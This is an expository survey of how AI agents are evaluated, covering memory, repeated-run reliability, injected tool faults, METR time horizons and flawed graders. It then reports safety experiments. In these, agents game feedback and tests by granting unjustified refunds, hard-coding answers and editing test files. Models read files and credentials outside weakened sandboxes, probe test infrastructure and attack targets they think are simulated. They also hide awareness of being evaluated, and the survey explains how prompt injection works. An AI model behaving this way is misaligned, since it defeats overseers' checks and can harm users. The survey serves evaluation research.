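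*Metis* (2026) first tested an agent on the full set of tasks used to build its memory, then tested it on each task using only lessons from earlier ones. The score was 22.3 points lower in the second test when the memory consisted of code, and 5.6 points lower when it consisted of text. Code can reproduce an old solution exactly, while a model can adapt written advice to a new case.

A bad lesson can also make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise complete. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined failures on tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory, and traced 52% of those failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. Most often, that item was wrong. The paper argues for giving the agent the evidence behind each lesson so that it can check the lesson before using it.

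There is less agreement on how much to keep. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that a growing store of raw trajectories also caused harm because the agent began to retrieve irrelevant ones, so keeping only records does not fully solve the problem. *XferAgent* (2026) tested several memory methods on GAIA, a question-answering benchmark. With one of the two models it used, all the competing methods scored below an agent without memory.

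By contrast, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* that DeepSeek-V3.2 kept improving on AppWorld as they added guidelines drawn from its own past attempts. With all 191 guidelines, it completed 9.5 percentage points more tasks than with none. They conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model. This fits Wang and colleagues' table, in which ExpeL's rules helped Qwen3-Coder-Next on every benchmark but badly hurt Llama-4-Scout's performance on ALFWorld. A developer who changes the model should therefore retest the old memory on tasks that did not contribute to it.

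## Reliability measured by repeated runs and injected faults

Most of the scores so far give the share of tasks that an agent completed, usually with one scored attempt at each. Such a score can show which of two methods works better. An airline deciding whether to let an agent change bookings unattended also needs to know, for example, whether the agent would succeed again on the same request and what it would do if a tool returned a wrong fare.

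### Repeated attempts at the same task

Reflexion's score over several retries was a form of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The chance that all k succeed is pass^k. If an agent completes a task with probability p in each run and the runs are independent,

pass^k = p^k

pass@k suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works. pass^k suits the airline, which needs every booking to be right. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k in 2024. For an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs, pass@8 is almost 100%, but pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

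On a whole benchmark, pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks, where p is the agent's chance of completing a given task in one run, so it depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of completing each task, while another always completes nine tenths of the tasks and never completes the rest. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first agent and 90% for the second. The second is also easier to manage, because its operator can find out which requests it can't handle and send those to a person.

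Real agents fall somewhere between the two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs each of its software tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average would be 50% and its pass^6 about 34%. Raising the average to the sixth power would instead give less than 2%. An average score is therefore not enough to calculate pass^k without running the tasks again.

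### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into consistency (whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes with changed conditions), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly). They measure these with twelve metrics. The one closest to pass^k is outcome consistency:

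C_out = (1/T) · Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the share of runs that succeeded on task t. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, until four readers pointed out the mistake.

The formula gives an agent that always fails a perfect consistency score. It also slightly overstates consistency when the number of runs is small. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and its expected score is 0.2.

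Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents answered the 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and handled 26 airline requests from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' inputs and outputs, and made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2. Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under one of these changes divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The table gives results from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the paper.

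| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to format changes | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

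Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy improved greatly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Part of this contrast arises because accuracy can start near zero, while a weak agent that fails consistently and has little confidence in its answers already earns a high reliability score. The least accurate of the 15 agents ranks fifth for outcome consistency. But the four most accurate agents are also the four most consistent, so the two qualities are not as separate as the conclusion suggests. The consistency levels are more worrying than the trend. Even at the highest outcome consistency, 0.87, two runs of the same task have different outcomes about 8% of the time, with one succeeding and the other failing. At 0.55, this happens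 about 28% of the time.

Discrimination is the chance that an agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its stated confidence was little help in choosing which results to check. Calibration, which compares average confidence with average success, has improved much more in recent models.

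On average, the agents kept 97% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only 86% when GPT-4o paraphrased the request, for example by changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Some of the loss from paraphrasing may come from small changes in meaning. The difference also depends on the kind of fault. The tool faults were mainly API, authentication and tool-calling errors, which usually come with a message the agent can read.

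The overall score excludes safety because an average would hide a rare disaster. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The tracker does not include Claude Opus 4.8 or the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models.

### Errors over many steps

The calculation for repeated runs also applies to the steps within one run. If a task needs 100 correct steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. This assumes that any error makes the task fail and that errors at different steps are independent.

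Agents break both assumptions. If an agent notices and repairs half of its errors, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing rises to 61%. But an agent also reads its earlier mistakes as part of its context and may build on them. If its error rate climbs steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last, its chance falls to about 13%. The actual chance can therefore be higher or lower than 37%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and found that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. A constant error rate would produce that pattern too, so the finding doesn't show whether repairing errors or building on them has the stronger effect.

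*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked at where long attempts go wrong. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, too many to describe in the context, so the agent has to search for the ones it needs. Every task requires at least five different tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of ten models, with 77.1% of answers correct, while GPT-5.4 scored 51.9% and two small models scored zero. Accuracy generally fell as the shortest possible solution got longer.

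In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent obtained something useful, then made a call that didn't help and never made progress again. Across four models, only 3.0% of failed attempts made any further progress after such a call. This figure excludes attempts in which the agent recovered and succeeded, so it does not measure how often agents recover. Before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed attempts, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward, but it tended to use whichever tools it had found most recently.

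### Faults without an error message

Liu and colleagues also replaced some of the tools on the way to a solution with faulty ones, always leaving at least one working route. An agent checking the status of a refund might get an explicit error, the status of the order instead, or the status "tuna". All four models in this experiment did worst when the replacement gave a wrong or useless answer without an error message. The agents were also more likely to use values from these tools in later calls, which spread the fault.

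GPT-5.4's score fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when the remaining route was the longest. In another test, the researchers told the agent to keep exploring whenever it was about to stop with a wrong answer. Each prompt implied that the answer was wrong, but most models gained less than five points even after several prompts. The study includes no Claude models and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.4.

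The "tuna" example would look odd to any careful reader. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used more plausible faults, such as changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated file systems, travel bookings and similar environments. Each faulty trial disrupted one tool call with a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a corrupted return value. Another model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

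The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the environments produce errors of their own, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected corruption. Instructing the agents to check every result made no difference. Models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without it. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but were no better at recovering.

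To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the environment after a fault with the state the same model had reached without one. Even without a fault, two runs ended in the same state in only 63.3% of cases. A missing tool lowered that figure to 39.9%, and it was the only fault whose effect clearly exceeded the ordinary variation between runs. Corrupted values made little difference, but this is only weakly reassuring. The fault occurred only once and changed what the tool reported, not the underlying data. The comparison also did not cover what the agent told the user, so an agent could quote a wrong balance and still count as having recovered. The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3, but none of the larger Claude models and no models from OpenAI or Google.

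Similar failures occur with software in real use. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested production APIs as agent tools. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with a search that returned no results. The agents tried a different search term in only 11 of those 94 cases and never found anything. One agent looking for a category tried "information security", "security" and "infosec", none of which the database recognised. It could have guessed the right term only by luck, because the empty result gave no hint. In 41% of cases with a silent failure, the agent wrongly told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. A list of accepted terms in the tool's reply would have shown the agents which terms would work, much as a clear error message would have helped with the flight date in the earlier example.

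About half the wrong answers in *SPRING-5* (2026), a benchmark for repairing tool documentation, came without any error, refusal or retry, so a monitor that looks only for those signs would have missed them.

### Which part of tool use fails

An agent can also fail when its tools work correctly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates four such failures: not calling a needed tool, ignoring its result, adding invented details to the result, and calling a tool for a question that doesn't need one. The benchmark has 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. For 750 of them, the tool returns a value that differs from what a model probably learned in training, so the answer shows whether the model used the tool's result. The other 250 need no tool. The table gives percentages for six of the 19 models. Its first four columns of figures cover the questions that need a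 tool, and the last covers those that don't.

| Model | Used correctly | Call skipped | Result ignored | Details invented | Needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
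| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Most models' main problem was failing to call a tool when they needed one, which a developer might fix with a clearer tool description or more training. Llama-3.1-70B called tools for 78% of the questions that didn't need one and failed to call one for 24% of those that did. Some of those missing calls may have been failed attempts, because Soni counts a call as skipped unless it is valid and the program executes it. Qwen2.5-72B is about the same size but made no needless calls, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

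A model that treats a surprising share price as suspect loses marks in *ToolFailBench*, but in Kraishan's experiment the same response would count as detecting a fault if the price had been corrupted. A sensible agent would check the price against another source, but Soni's design prevents this because the model must answer as soon as it has the tool's result. The ranking omits Gemini, Claude Opus and full-size GPT-5 models, and each model answered each question only once.

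### Time horizons

METR measures how success changes with the length of a task. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR (2026) gives the general formula

horizon at success rate p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80%, the horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

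GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. By extrapolation, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Even so, the estimate shows how much the horizon depends on the success rate a user can accept.

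If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, since log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32. The ratio was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated in February 2026 to have a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. A constant error rate can't explain ratios this low. More likely, tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, so an agent fails some short tasks every time and completes some long ones.

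The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time people take to do the tasks, and agents usually finish faster. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent could do half of what an employee does in two hours, because most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people new to the project.

The long time horizons estimated for recent models are also imprecise. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had become too easy. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for just five of those. In May METR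 added a notice that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate.

METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It gives no success rate, but METR's headline figures are normally for a 50% success rate. At 80%, the task length would be considerably shorter.

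The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of the horizon may also not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

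METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributed longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and stronger reasoning and tool use. "Reliability" has a different meaning there than in the work of Rabanser and colleagues, who found small reliability gains, so the two findings need not conflict. An agent can get through more steps without a fatal error, which lengthens its horizon, and still give different results when it repeats a task near the limit of its ability.

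### Faulty graders, simulated customers and tests that are too easy

All these measurements depend on the benchmark scoring the agents correctly. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was much higher on the remaining tasks. Calibration also improved, since a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve. With only 26 tasks, each one is worth almost four percentage points.

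GAIA had errors that raised some scores and lowered others. The Princeton team found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer, and that many had looked up answers on websites where they were posted. The same scaffold lacked a piece of software, so agents failed every task with an Excel file. The team fixed these problems before its latest results. METR has people review runs that may involve reward hacking before it publishes a score, which is one reason an evaluation takes a week or two.

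In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. The model may leave out a detail or word a request differently from one run to the next, so some of an agent's apparent inconsistency may come from the simulated customer. Real customers also vary, probably more, but a failure caused by the simulation is weak evidence about the agent.

A grader also has to check both the final data and how the agent produced it. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that appeared to succeed at every step and reported that it had finished, although the stored data was wrong. Only a check of the final database caught the error. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 50 runs arranged so that the agent gave the correct value without consulting the document or without cross-checking it. Scoring the answers flagged none of the 50, while simple rules applied to the record of tool calls flagged them all. The planted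 faults were exactly the ones the rules look for, so this doesn't show how many other faults the rules would catch.

When a program can't judge the result, benchmarks often use language models as graders, and the choice of grader affects the score. On *ToolFailBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 used tools correctly on 68.9% of questions according to fixed rules alone, and on 76.5% when two language models also voted. Kraishan's judge agreed with a human on 86% of trials, so differences of a few percentage points in the detection rates may not be reliable.

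Tasks that a program can score may also be the ones at which agents do best. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 and 41 times longer than those for work inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks differ, so this doesn't make METR's measurements wrong, but it is a strong reason not to apply them to ordinary research work. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch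 expects of an employee.

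## Safety experiments in simulated environments

An airline can't safely use real bookings to test whether its agent would obey an instruction planted in a customer's email. Researchers therefore stage such hazards in a simulated shop, file system or company network, where a wrong action does no real harm. They can run one scenario many times, count the bad outcomes, and change one thing at a time, such as the agent's memory, to look for the cause. They can also include in every run a hazard that might take years to appear in ordinary use.

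### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

An agent that learns from feedback gets better at whatever the feedback measures. Reward hacking occurs when the agent scores well on a measure while defeating the measure's purpose, and it can happen without any change to the agent's weights. Suppose customers rate each conversation with a customer service agent, and the agent keeps a record of the ratings. Customers like refunds, so an agent that repeats whatever earned a high rating may raise its ratings by granting more unjustified refunds.

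Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated such an agent for 100 rounds of customer service, using the model Qwen2.5-72B. Every ten rounds they gave it ten test requests and measured the share of unsafe responses. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This reading of the logs is plausible, but confirming it would require rerunning the simulation without that one customer.

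To test more models, the researchers wrote the agent's history by hand. They made 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with records of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the records, but with them an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

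For coding agents, the feedback usually comes from tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Other tests, which the agents could not see, combined the same features in the way a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the agents did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The researchers treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking. Some of it may not be reward hacking, because an agent can build each feature honestly and still fail to make them work together. Smaller models would probably fail at this more often, which could also help explain their larger gap.

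*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested whether coding agents cheat on programming problems when they can easily write the expected answers into their programs or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly in some cases, and Google's Gemini CLI also misbehaved. A language model acting as judge detected the clear cases very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

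Hidden tests can miss cheating because the cheat may produce a correct program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several shortcuts of this kind, such as finding the original fix in a project's history instead of working it out. The code then passes every test, and only the trajectory shows that the agent did no debugging. If a developer uses those tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, training will make the shortcut more likely.

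Impossible tasks show how far an agent may go to get a score. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that it had no honest solution. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

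### How harmless experience can weaken refusals

The agent in the refund simulation learned a bad lesson, but an agent can also become less safe by learning lessons unrelated to safety. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software bugs for three rounds and record reusable strategies. They then put those strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful programs.

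They ran a similar experiment on an agent's workflow, the sequence of model calls that its scaffold makes. They searched automatically, over 20 rounds, for the workflow that solved the largest number of ordinary programming problems. The table shows, in per cent, how both agents responded to requests for harmful programs. The last column shows the results after the researchers added a short warning to the prompt.

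| What changed | Response | Before | After | After, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory of coding strategies | Produced a harmful program | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Produced a harmful program | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

After the memory built up, a quarter of responses were neither refusals nor successful harmful programs, so harm rose less than refusals fell. The rise was still large for an agent that had only practised fixing bugs. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model relied on its past experience without judging the new request. Another possible explanation is that the model treats any request as a programming job to finish when its context is full of programming advice. When the researchers warned the model that the memories were for reference only and that it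 had to decide independently, it recovered a little over a quarter of the lost refusals. The same kind of warning reduced unsafe responses in the 40 hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

The workflow result has a more specific cause, which is how the best workflow combined its answers. It wrote three answers separately, then merged them in a final step that tended to favour the most detailed one. This preference is harmless on ordinary problems, but when the request was for malicious software, the final step chose a working program over a harmless imitation that only printed messages.

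Updating a model's weights had similar effects. When models trained on programming problems they had written themselves, their safety scores declined gradually, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A computer-use agent that trained on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

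In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for the same risks. They report that reward hacking through memory and unsafe reuse of tools persist at non-negligible levels, and that safety reminders in the prompt give "only superficial protection". They also studied agents on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, and found that reading and posting there may not make agents less safe. Several of these researchers also worked on the 2025 study, so this is not an independent replication.

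### Tools that an agent writes or finds

Some agents write small programs during one task and save them as tools for later ones. A tool that was adequate for the first task may be dangerous in a later one. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks to test this. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive, then one that might contain a maliciously chosen file location.

Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The tool had a security flaw in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Inspecting each tool when the agent saves it would therefore catch only about half of the unsafe cases. The 65.5% figure doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from reuse, because an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might make the same mistakes.

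The results for individual models are less certain, because a single case changes a model's unsafe rate by four percentage points and because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest unsafe rate at 56%, also judged the attempts.

In a more realistic example, an agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and telephone numbers, from customer records. The agent later used it on medical records, where the tool left in patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify someone. Neither the tool nor the agent's use of it would have caused an error message.

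Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the samples. When instructed to assess each project's safety first, that model refused 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2.7% to 68.5%. These are large improvements, but every sample was malicious, so the test didn't measure how many safe projects the instruction would make an agent reject, which a developer would also need to know.

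### Why agents can't reliably separate instructions from data

An ordinary program keeps commands separate from data. If a passenger's surname is also a command word, the booking system stores it without executing it. A language model receives the traveller's request and a stranger's email in the same context, with no such barrier between them, which makes prompt injection possible.

Markers in the context show which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority. But training only makes the model less likely to follow an instruction that it should have ignored in a tool's text. The model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. If a traveller asks the agent to "do what the airline's email says", the email's instructions are part of the job. The agent has to judge which of them serve the user's purpose,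 and an attacker can write text designed to make that judgement fail.

Recent models resist such attacks far better than earlier ones. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. *Overview*, an outsider's summary of the company's safety report on the model, reports that the success rate of prompt injections fell from about 20% to near zero. But an attack can still be likely to succeed over long use, even if the rate on a benchmark is low. If each hostile text has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an agent that reads 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of following at least one. Attackers can improve on these odds by revising a text until it works, then using it against every agent that runs on the same model.

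A defence makes an agent less useful whenever it blocks legitimate work. Anthropic's filters against misuse give some idea of how large this loss can be, although they screen for dangerous requests rather than injected instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, while Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. If the company is right and the requests were similar, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection. An agent trained to distrust its documents may likewise ignore a genuine notice that a flight has changed. Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by limiting the agent's permissions, so that a successful injection can do less.

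### Using files and passwords outside the task

An agent can also overstep its authority when no attacker is involved. For example, an agent trying to waive a traveller's change fee might find a manager's password in a shared folder and use it. The traveller gets the result they asked for, but nobody gave the agent permission to act as the manager.

In November 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The last two rates are too close to rank those models. The fall from 39% is large, but the remaining risk matters for an agent that works all day. If an agent came across ten such opportunities and its decisions were independent, the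 probability that it would take at least one would be 99% at the rate for Mythos 5 and 27% at the rate for Mythos 5.2.

These results also apply to a product that anyone can buy. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards target dangerous requests from users, which is a different problem from an agent that goes beyond an ordinary request.

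Developers' own tests don't find everything. In its safety report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the severity as low. It also rated the overall risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Newer models overstep less often, but the reason is unclear. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about the improvement since then. Newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise that they are being tested.

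### When a model suspects a test

In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). A model may consider this possibility without believing it, and even a model that believes it is being tested may not act differently.

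One of Anthropic's measures comes closer to capturing an effect on behaviour. An automated investigator examines the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and tasks, and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. A score of 6 out of 10 means that the internal evidence connects this awareness to a specific choice. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The score doesn't show whether the choice became safer or more dangerous, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about either.

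Researchers can't rule out such awareness by reading what a model writes. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

The best way to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is to vary that awareness while keeping the scenario the same. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, describes experiments of this kind in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Removing the model's awareness increased its covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Tests would then underestimate the danger of models that recognise they are being tested.

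This could greatly affect the sandbox results. Suppose suspicion of a test prevented every overstep in the runs where it influenced the model. If that was 43% of runs, the 3.1% average would mean an overstep rate of 5.4% in the others. If it was 96%, the rate in the others would be 78%. Both cases are extreme, and the 43% and 96% figures come from different tests. But a 3.1% average is compatible with very different behaviour outside a test, and only an experiment like Hobbhahn's could narrow the range.

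Believing that nothing is real can also have the opposite effect, because a model may attack a target it thinks is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which models entered real systems after their instructions had described a simulation. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

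Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found much the same when they recreated one of AISI's own incidents in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. If the mistaken belief had been the only cause of the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

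### Whether staged scenarios exaggerate

The opposite objection is that simulations make agents look more dangerous than they are, because researchers choose situations in which something can go wrong. In these experiments, all 371 software samples contained malicious code, the sandbox was deliberately weak, and the hand-written records made a bad shortcut look successful. A deployed agent may go months without encountering anything similar.

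This is a good objection to reading the percentages as rates of harm in ordinary use. The probability of harm on a given task is

P(harm) = P(hazard) × P(harm | hazard)

and a staged scenario measures only the last term. If one task in 10,000 gave an agent access to a password it shouldn't use, a rate of 3.1% would mean about three violations per million tasks, and 39% would mean 39. Researchers can't get the first term from a simulation, because they decide how often the hazard occurs.

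The objection is weaker against comparisons. The coding agent received the same kinds of harmful request before and after it built up its memory, so the difficulty of the requests can't explain why it refused far fewer afterwards. Shao and colleagues also got similar results when the agent gathered its own experience in simulated conversations instead of using hand-written records. Comparisons between models are less reliable because Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested more often than the earlier models were, which may explain some of its better behaviour.

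Simulations can also miss dangers, because researchers test only the hazards they have thought of and stop after a fixed number of rounds. If Shao and colleagues had ended their customer-service simulation after 50 rounds, they would have concluded that the agent's memory was safe.

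## Usage records and incident reports from deployed agents

Usage records include uneventful actions as well as hazardous ones, so they give a better estimate than simulations of how often agents meet hazards in ordinary work. Incident reports don't count uneventful actions, but they describe real losses in more detail than usage statistics can.

### How long agents work and what they do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other firms' software uses Claude, and on interactive use of Claude Code.

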